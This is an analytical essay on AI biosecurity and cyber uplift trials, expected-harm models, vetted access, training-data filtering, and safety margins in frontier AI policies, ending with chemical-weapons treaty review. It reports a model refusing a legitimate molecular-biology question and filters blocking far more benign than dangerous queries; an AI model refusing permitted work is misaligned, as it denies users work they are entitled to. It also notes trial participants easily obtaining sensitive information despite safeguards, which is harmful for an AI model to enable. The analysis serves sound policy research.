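The models seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also got further through the procedures, completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

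The result on the full sequence is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

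That conclusion applies to the models of mid-2025. Participants began with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. They also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the result doesn't depend on how well those classifiers worked. The study appeared in February 2026, and by the end of that year all of these models were well behind the best available. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that long trials can't keep up with commercial releases, and recommends running separate trials about every six months to check what benchmarks mean in practice.

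### Wrong advice and inexperienced hands

The low completion rates seemed to support the view that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by doing something and can't easily write down. If so, better models might help novices very little.

A later study of the trial's transcripts and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates this. It looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to make the right product, so most seemed to have failed at the bench.

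But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is generous, since the people who got good advice from the models may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness, and developers can improve that advice.

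Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Those models still make other mistakes. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. A model had to adapt the procedure and work out which later steps the change affected. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Novices often can't catch the errors in such an answer, though an experienced biologist might.

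*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. Hong and colleagues had expected keeping cells alive to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the novices did it with only the internet. But fewer than one in 15 in either group completed the core sequence, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A real attacker would have to do both, but might have much longer than eight weeks.

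This disagreement affects how developers test models. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a *bottleneck assessment*, a developer asks experts which obstacle stops most would-be attackers and then tests whether a model removes it. If the experts name hands-on skill, a model that only gives good written advice passes because it doesn't remove that obstacle. The notebooks suggest that experts can misjudge where people get stuck, even after watching them for eight weeks.

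Automation may also shift the obstacle from running experiments to building and maintaining the laboratory. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. People still built it, stocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. AutoDNA's creators didn't measure how much a novice would gain from using it.

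### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks that required no lab work. Their 57 novices answered questions and worked on design problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. People with AI models, again mostly from the first half of 2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

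Despite the multiplier, most answers given with AI were still wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, according to the newsletter post *Novice Uplift?*. The design was also less rigorous than the laboratory trial's. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, but had the other 10 alternate between working with and without AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

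AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use the models they already have. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

Anthropic's trials with experts show how hard it can be to use uplift as a threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that experts' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set its warning level at a ratio of 2 in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no uncertainty intervals, so it is unclear whether 1.97 was really below 2 or whether the later decline was real.

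Uplift trials also don't separate good uses from bad ones. A rise in the share of beginners who can keep cells alive would be a good result in a university biology course. Estimating harm from uplift requires further estimates of how many people would use the help to attack others and how much damage they would do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial and its implications. The respondents, who had good forecasting records or relevant expertise, associated a future fivefold uplift in the laboratory with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their answers are the nearest thing in this field to a dose-response relation, but they are informed guesses.

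### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Cyber defence offers more to count. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the number roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000. Defenders also had to pick them out of a list twice as long. These figures don't measure how many attacks succeeded, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

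Many of the software flaws that AI models have found were years old, and criminals might have found them first. Finding a flaw clearly helps defenders if someone writes a fix and users install it before attackers can exploit the flaw, but fixes are lagging. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some reports may have been recent, and some maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger doesn't show, but a gap this large suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step.

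The same model can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the people who maintain the software have time to fix the flaws it finds. A large software company can assign engineers to hundreds of reports a month, but a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings can't, and anyone else whose model finds an unrepaired flaw could exploit it.

### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to combine this kind of evidence in one calculation, building on Koessler and colleagues' case for using risk estimates to set capability thresholds. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the average harm per success. They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and multiply it by an *exposure* factor that depends on how the developer releases the model and equals 1 for public access.

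An invented case shows the steps. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $1 million, and a new model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%:

without AI: 1,000 × 1% × $1 million = $10 million

with AI: 1,000 × 2% × $1 million = $20 million

added harm: $20 million − $10 million = $10 million

If the developer restricts the model so that exposure falls to 0.3, the added harm is $3 million. Because the factors multiply, the added harm under public access would triple to $30 million if the model also made attacks cheap enough to double the number of attempts.

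For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. Where the table shows a range for an exposure factor, the factor varies with the attacker's skill.

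| How the developer releases the model | Exposure | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the threshold in California's law for property damage from a single catastrophic incident. The comparison is loose because their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

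The calculation is more useful for exposing assumptions than for its totals. For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, Anterola and colleagues assume 5,000 extra attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, which comes to $12 billion. The 60% comes from an evaluation in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier evaluation found 3 of 10, which would halve the total. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives a success rate of 8.4% and a total of about $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues point out this sevenfold difference and describe the exposure factors as their own uncited estimates.

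The total also depends little on the capability they propose to test. Under their assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, mostly through phishing, fraudulent emails and other low-skill crime. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

Their proposed cyber threshold doesn't rely on the dollar figures. It would require extra safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per attempt. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. But with the interval they specify, one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so one lucky run would be enough. Requiring the lower end to be above, say, 5% would fix this.

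A larger problem is that the calculation sets the benefit to defenders at zero. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this, and check what happens if better defences stop up to 75% of the added low-skill crime. The total falls to $30.7 billion, still far above their limit. But better defences would also stop some of the crime that happens without AI, which causes much larger losses than the added crime. If defenders used AI to prevent 12% of all losses, including the new ones, they would cancel out the whole $67.9 billion. Nobody has measured what share they prevent, so the calculation can't show whether releasing such a model does more harm than good.

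### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues conclude that cyber risk can be modelled roughly, but they decline to give a figure for biological risk. Analysts can use breach reports, insurance claims and simulated networks to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime risk. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the recorded number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no records to check their estimates against.

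A biological attack also has several stages, and the attacker has to complete every one. In a simplified example with three stages, planning succeeds half the time, laboratory work 2% of the time and release 10% of the time:

50% × 2% × 10% = 0.1%

A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the total to only 0.2%, while one that raised success in the laboratory from 2% to 20% would raise it to 1%. The laboratory trial therefore matters much more than another written test. Anterola and colleagues would want a threshold to respond to uplift at the stages that now stop people, which are also the stages with the least data. They also warn that someone who fails to obtain materials by one route may try another, so treating each stage as a single barrier understates the danger.

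UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a project that will study how well benchmark scores correspond to what people can do in a real laboratory. The results could improve the estimate for one stage of a risk model, but they couldn't show how many people want to carry out an attack.

The benefits in biology are just as hard to estimate. The UK government thinks they are substantial. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments for using AI against biological threats. If the laboratory helps stop one pandemic, the benefit could exceed every cost in this section, but nobody can defensibly estimate the probability of that either.

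### Vetted access

If regulators can't separate good uses from bad ones by capability, they can try to distinguish between users instead. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for life sciences research, only to organisations it considers eligible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to use it since September 2026. Anthropic similarly reserved Mythos 5 for trusted security organisations. Registration under the US select agent rules works much the same way.

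Vetting should work best against unskilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues guess that it would cut their exposure to 0.1% of what public access gives them, but would cut the exposure of a hostile state's agents only to about 9%, because a state can set up a convincing front company. There is little evidence for the exact numbers, but the direction is plausible. Vetting therefore suits thresholds about novices better than thresholds about well-resourced experts.

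Vetting disadvantages people who look unusual to the company doing it. A pharmaceutical firm can fill in the forms and prove that its network is secure. An independent researcher, a small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains software may not be able to, even though the volunteer, with a backlog of unrepaired flaws, arguably needs the strongest model most.

Everyone who doesn't pass gets a model with stricter filters, which sometimes misclassify questions. When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate questions than dangerous ones. For example, if ten of a million biology questions come from attackers, a filter that blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest would block about ten dangerous questions and 10,000 legitimate ones.

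*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes this from the user's side. Claude's filters had once blocked an explanation of what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of a DNA sequence, and a basic idea in the field), though in the same week the model freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September 2026, the author and a colleague asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to detect the microbe causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four leading models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek, whose answer cost five cents. The colleague, an expert on the method, scored the best two answers, both from models with downloadable weights, at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

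One question and one judge aren't enough to establish how often this happens, but here the refusal delayed a legitimate user and wouldn't have stopped an attacker, who could have asked DeepSeek. Specialised biology tools are often just as easy to get. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and more dangerous tools were no harder to obtain than others. Vetting by one company adds the most protection when its model can do something that freely available models can't.

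### Filtering the training data

Unlike vetting, filtering dangerous material out of the training data affects every user equally. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that when other researchers fine-tuned the model on 110 harmful human-infecting viruses, it acquired a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

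The filter did make the missing ability harder to obtain, because anyone who wanted it had to collect the data, know how to fine-tune a model and pay for the computing. Even then, the result was only modest. That may be enough to stop a novice, but it probably wouldn't stop a trained biologist, and the genomes of most known viruses are in public databases. Filtering is also weaker for a general-purpose model that can search the web, because the model may find and read the documents that its developer left out.

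Filtering is less selective than vetting because it removes knowledge for every user. Vaccine designers want to know which variants will evade immunity, and a model trained without data on human viruses is worse at predicting this. The developer can't restore the knowledge by changing a hospital's account settings, and would have to train a second version and control who gets it. A developer that filters its public model will therefore probably also want vetted access to an unfiltered one, with the drawbacks of both methods.

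Regulators can also separate good uses from harmful ones when someone turns a design into physical material. Most people who want to build a virus from its sequence have to order DNA, and companies that make DNA can check both the customer and the sequence. This check happens after the AI model has responded, so it doesn't affect people who only want an answer. But Chan and colleagues warn that screening often looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI tools can now design quite different sequences with the same function.

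## Safety margins in rules for AI

Uplift trials, cyber ranges and compute counts can all wrongly place a model above or below a threshold. Toxicologists expect errors of this kind, so they set limits well below the dose at which they think harm begins. A *safety margin* is the distance between the point where a rule requires action and the point where experts think the danger starts. Several AI rules now require one, even though AI has no equivalent of a dose that can be divided to set a lower limit.

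### Two jobs for an uncertainty factor

EPA divides a dose measured in rats by 10 to correct for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats, which would make the dose too high for them.

Uncertainty factors also determine who bears the burden of missing evidence. Since 1996, US pesticide law has required EPA to apply an extra tenfold factor to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different factor would be safe for them. Part of the extra factor covers missing studies, so it may apply where there is no measurement to adjust. This puts the burden on the manufacturer, who can pay for the missing study to try to get a higher limit. If the law assumed safety until someone proved harm, the manufacturer would be better off not doing the study.

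Correcting a measurement to find a safe level requires a dose-response relation. Dividing a dose of 10 mg/kg by 100 makes sense when rats showed no effect at that dose and smaller doses do less harm. Halving a score of 150 on Epoch's capability index, by contrast, is meaningless because the index has no natural zero. Evaluators can halve a time horizon, but nobody has found a horizon below which models do no harm. Correcting an AI score can therefore improve an estimate of what a model can do, but it can't establish a safe level.

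Deciding what a rule should require when the risk is uncertain takes much less knowledge. The rule needs a default, such as "apply the stronger safeguards unless tests show that the model is well below the threshold", and some idea of what evidence would override it. The people writing the rule have to agree that more of the capability means more danger, but not on how much more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar margins, calling for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce.

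The default is hard to overturn for AI. A pesticide maker can commission the missing study, but an AI developer can only report failed attempts to elicit the dangerous capability. That evidence is good enough when a model fails at every remotely relevant task. It becomes less convincing as the model approaches the threshold, so the default will apply in more cases as models improve.

### Margins in current and past AI rules

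The EU has the broadest requirement. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of:

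- the sources of risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment";
- the assessments, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- the safeguards, for example "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

The code doesn't say how large the margin should be. It requires developers to give the EU's AI Office details of the margin before release, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have reached. If they can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, they must act before proceeding, for instance by restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then assess the model again.

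In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) wanted its tests to raise an alarm while a model was still at one-sixth of the level of concern, measured in *effective compute*. This is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same capability without better training techniques. The company was to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. A model just below the alarm threshold at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next, reaching 4/6, or about 67%, of the level of concern. The rest of the margin let training continue while evaluators worked.

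If a test triggered the alarm before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic was to pause training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones proved overcautious. If the model had already passed the level of concern, staff were to lock down access to the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

Anthropic couldn't connect its tests to its sixfold compute buffer. For the threshold on autonomous models, a model would trigger the alarm by passing half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass. The company chose 50% as a conservative figure to provide the buffer, but a share of tasks and a multiple of compute are different quantities. In an October 2024 entry of its policy log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict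 a buffer with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure that month. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

That explanation is fair, since false precision would have helped nobody. But when data are weaker, EPA applies a larger safety factor, whereas Anthropic removed the figure that outsiders could have checked. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

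Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a rule that required the company to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 without having established that the model needed them. It had been able to determine that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but it had expected that this might be harder for later models and had prepared the safeguards in advance.

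Anthropic could make the decision without knowing how harm rises with capability, and could relax the safeguards if further tests cleared the model. The restrictions on users were narrow, covering extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not single facts that are commonly available. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it took precautions because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

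Google DeepMind (2024) introduced early-warning tests that would run often enough to give notice before a model reached a *Critical Capability Level*, at which it could pose a severe risk without safeguards. The latest version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets *alert thresholds* to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. In April 2026, the company added *Tracked Capability Levels* for significant risks that may appear at lower capabilities.

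When a model triggers an alert at Google DeepMind, the company analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risks seem acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. Under the company's framework, a model is acceptable when the assessment indicates that it has reached none of the listed levels. Anthropic's 2025 rule was stricter about doubtful cases because it also covered models that the company couldn't show were far enough below its threshold.

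| Margin | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU code: a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" | In force for companies that signed the code |
| Anthropic: sixfold buffer in effective compute | Dropped in October 2024 |
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards unless a model is shown to be far below a threshold | Replaced in February 2026 by risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry; the company says it will maintain or improve the safeguards it activated in 2025 |
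| Google DeepMind: alert thresholds below critical levels | In force as company policy |

Anthropic had difficulty overturning the default shortly before it replaced its rule. On February 10, 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not depend on that judgement alone.

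### A worked margin

Suppose a regulator has decided that models with a time horizon of 100 hours need stronger safeguards. The limit is invented, and evaluators test the leading models every three months. Time horizons currently double about every 3.6 months, by METR's estimate, so the margin has to allow for growth between tests. It also has to allow for weak elicitation, for which this example assumes a factor of 2:

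growth between tests: 2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.78

combined factor: 1.78 × 2 ≈ 3.56

alarm: 100 hours ÷ 3.56 ≈ 28 hours, or 28% of the limit

A model that scores just under 28 hours might manage 56 with better tools, and its successor might manage 100 three months later. METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so they would be close to the 28-hour threshold.

The result depends heavily on the elicitation factor and the time between tests:

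| Assumed elicitation factor | Tests every month | Every three months | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 28% | 16% |
| 3.4 | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| 10 | 8% | 6% | 3% |

More frequent testing lets the regulator set the alarm closer to the limit, which gives developers a reason to accept the extra tests. The calculation also assumes that safeguards are ready when the alarm goes off. If preparing them takes another two months, the margin has to cover five months of growth, a factor of 2.6, and the alarm falls to 19% of the limit. A developer can avoid this larger margin by preparing safeguards early, as Anthropic did before releasing Opus 4.

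This margin leaves out the EU code's third concern, that safeguards may fail. Evaluators could allow for that by assuming a higher failure rate than they measured, though the size of the increase would also be a guess. For example, if a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests in tests, they might assume that determined attackers would get 5% through, and ask whether the risk would still be acceptable.

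### Evidence for the factors

Toxicologists began with round numbers too, but they have since found some support for them. Large animals generally clear chemicals from their bodies more slowly, relative to their weight, than small ones. A common rule of thumb is that the clearance rate rises with body weight to the power of 3/4, so the same dose per kilogram has a stronger effect on a larger animal. For a 70 kg person and a 0.25 kg rat, the difference is:

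(70 ÷ 0.25)^(1/4) ≈ 4.1

International guidance on chemical safety divides the safety factor of 10 for differences between animals and people into about 4 for how the body handles a chemical and 2.5 for how sensitive its tissues are. When toxicologists have good data on a chemical, they can replace either number with one based on those data. They can also compare the default with what happened in several species and, for some chemicals, in people.

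Reasonable evidence also supports the growth factor in the AI example. Shortening the doubling time by 10%, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's check, would raise the factor only from 1.78 to 1.90 and lower the alarm from 28% to 26%.

There is no comparable evidence for the elicitation factor. In the Lyptus study of hacking tasks, a larger token budget made one model's time horizon 3.4 times as long, so a factor of 2 would have been too small. But this result covers only one model and one kind of task. The 4.3-fold gain from teams of agents was in test performance, so it can't be averaged with a ratio of time horizons.

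The right factor probably also differs between risks. Google DeepMind's framework calls for conservative tests because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its evaluators do. It makes an exception for AI research because the company doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder at that than it does, and the company may use its own rate of progress as evidence. This distinction is sensible because a company that uses its model for research every day has less reason to worry that a short test missed something, though it still has to allow for better methods it hasn't invented yet.

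Evaluators could get better evidence for setting safety margins by measuring what the EU code calls the "historical accuracy of similar assessments." They could record each model's score before release, then the best score anyone gets from the same model on the same tasks over the following year. With records for 40 models, a regulator could pick the smallest safety factor that would have been large enough for 38 of them. The regulator should round that factor up, because the best later score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do, and newer models gain more from large computing budgets than older ones did.

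The 100-hour limit would still be a guess even if the elicitation factor were well supported. EPA starts from a dose that did no visible harm in an experiment, and the factors it applies are less certain than that dose. In the AI example, the number that the regulator divides has the least evidence behind it.

### Sudden jumps

A margin based on a trend gives little protection if the next model is far better than the last, as GPT-6 Astra was on AISI's hardest cyber range. Anthropic's reasons for thinking that its missing buffer posed little risk in 2024 depended on capabilities improving fairly smoothly with scale, as it said they then were. It also said that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

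Some jumps in measured capability come from how evaluators score the test. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. At 80% reliability per step, it completes the attack about 1% of the time (0.8^20). At 95%, it succeeds about 36% of the time. An evaluator who records only complete attacks sees the jump from 1% to 36%, while one who records individual steps sees a rise from 80% to 95% and might have had some warning. Alarms should therefore use the steps as well as the final result wherever evaluators can score them separately.

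Testing during development also reduces how far a model's capabilities can jump between tests. The EU code calls for lighter tests at trigger points that a developer can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools a model receives. A trigger based on compute would prompt a test even if a very large training run began and ended between two quarterly tests.

Safety margins can't cover every jump in capability, because a large enough jump will exceed any finite margin. For a new generation of models, starting with the stricter safeguards and relaxing them once tests justify it works better than using a larger margin. The developer doesn't have to forecast the size of the jump, but the safeguards must be strong enough for whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

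### Alarms that every model sets off

Multiplying cautious factors together can make the combined margin much more cautious than each factor alone, a problem familiar to toxicologists. If two independent factors each have a 5% chance of needing to be larger than 10, the chance that their product needs to be larger than 100 is much smaller than 5%. Under one common statistical assumption, a combined factor of about 26 would be enough in 95% of cases. The AI margin in the worked example has less of this problem because its growth factor is a central estimate instead of a worst case. It may still count some progress twice, since better tools contribute both to the growth in time horizons and to the gains from elicitation.

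Because AI is progressing quickly, an overly cautious limit does less harm than it would for chemicals. An unnecessarily low limit on a pesticide may restrict farmers for decades. For AI, a factor of 3.56 is only 1.83 doublings, so at the current rate the leading models would set off the alarm about 6.6 months before they measured 100 hours. With an elicitation factor of 10, they would set it off about 15 months before. If progress slowed, a mistaken alarm would last longer.

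Older and smaller models would stay below the threshold at first, but more of them would cross it each year. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter raised this concern about the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. They had assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest it.

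A threshold that every leading model crosses can still be useful if it triggers a proportionate response. More thorough testing costs little compared with training a model, and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards did not affect most people's use of Opus 4. Broader filters are more disruptive because they also block legitimate research questions. A regulator who expects many false alarms should therefore require more thorough tests first and reserve broad restrictions for models that still look dangerous afterwards.

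The rules also need a way to clear a model, or the default restriction becomes permanent. Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's framework both let the company revise an alarm that goes off too early. A company could also use this provision to remove an inconvenient alarm, so it matters who approves the revision.

### Who chooses the margin

Developers currently choose most of their own margins. Frontier Risk's newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy shows how easily a voluntary margin can disappear. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP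 v3.0* is more forgiving, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow.

The best reply is that European law now backs the EU code. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to models for evaluation and requiring corrective measures. The office can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act, but they can use other ways to show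 that they do.

Enforcement only partly answers the objection, because a word as vague as "appropriate" is hard to enforce. METR (2025) also asks for "appropriate safety margins" in its template to help companies comply with the code. A developer that allows a factor of 1.5 for weak elicitation and one that allows 5 could both describe their margins as appropriate. The AI Office will at least receive both explanations, and can ask the first developer to justify trusting its tests so much more.

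The office could go further and publish default factors, like the American rule for children and pesticides. It might set the elicitation factor at 5 unless a developer had evidence for a smaller one, such as long runs with large token budgets, fine-tuning on correct examples and a good record on earlier models. The 5 would be as arbitrary as toxicology's first 10, but everyone would know it in advance, and developers would have a reason to collect the evidence needed to lower it. Without a default, a model that its developer tests only briefly gets a lower score and so appears further from the threshold.

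## Review against criteria instead of fixed lists and numbers

A safety margin needs a number to apply to, and for some hazards nobody has a good number. Regulators of physical hazards face this problem too. When any list would be incomplete or any cutoff arbitrary, they often use *criteria-based review*, in which qualified reviewers weigh stated factors and then decide.

### Chemical weapons defined by purpose

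The Chemical Weapons Convention could not list every poison that someone might use as a weapon. Chemists keep making new ones, and many old ones have ordinary uses. The treaty therefore defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. According to the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions*, an Indian government guide, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

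Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Police can use tear gas to control a riot, but the treaty forbids armies from using it as a method of warfare.

A chemical doesn't have to be on a list to count as a chemical weapon, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a model United Nations conference, points out. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's three schedules, and water companies use it by the tonne. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of it on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. That was a chemical attack under the treaty, and so was the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury a month earlier, although Novichok agents were not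 yet on a schedule.

Reviewers can compare what a company holds with what it says it is doing, so they don't need to know its intentions. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for pen ink and a precursor of mustard gas. Suppose an ink maker uses 10 tonnes a year. A stock of 12 tonnes fits that business, but a stock of 300 tonnes would last 30 years, and the company would need to explain it.

In the treaty text reproduced by Lewik, the schedules have the narrower purpose of identifying precursors for verification. A plant generally has to declare its work with a Schedule 2 chemical above one tonne a year, and its production of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes. Inspectors use these thresholds to decide where to look. The thresholds don't set a safe amount, and even half a kilogram of an unlisted poison is a weapon if it was made to kill people.

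This flexibility makes enforcement slow. The OPCW published its finding on Douma in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Someone who read only the text would probably expect these inspections to be one of the treaty's main tools.

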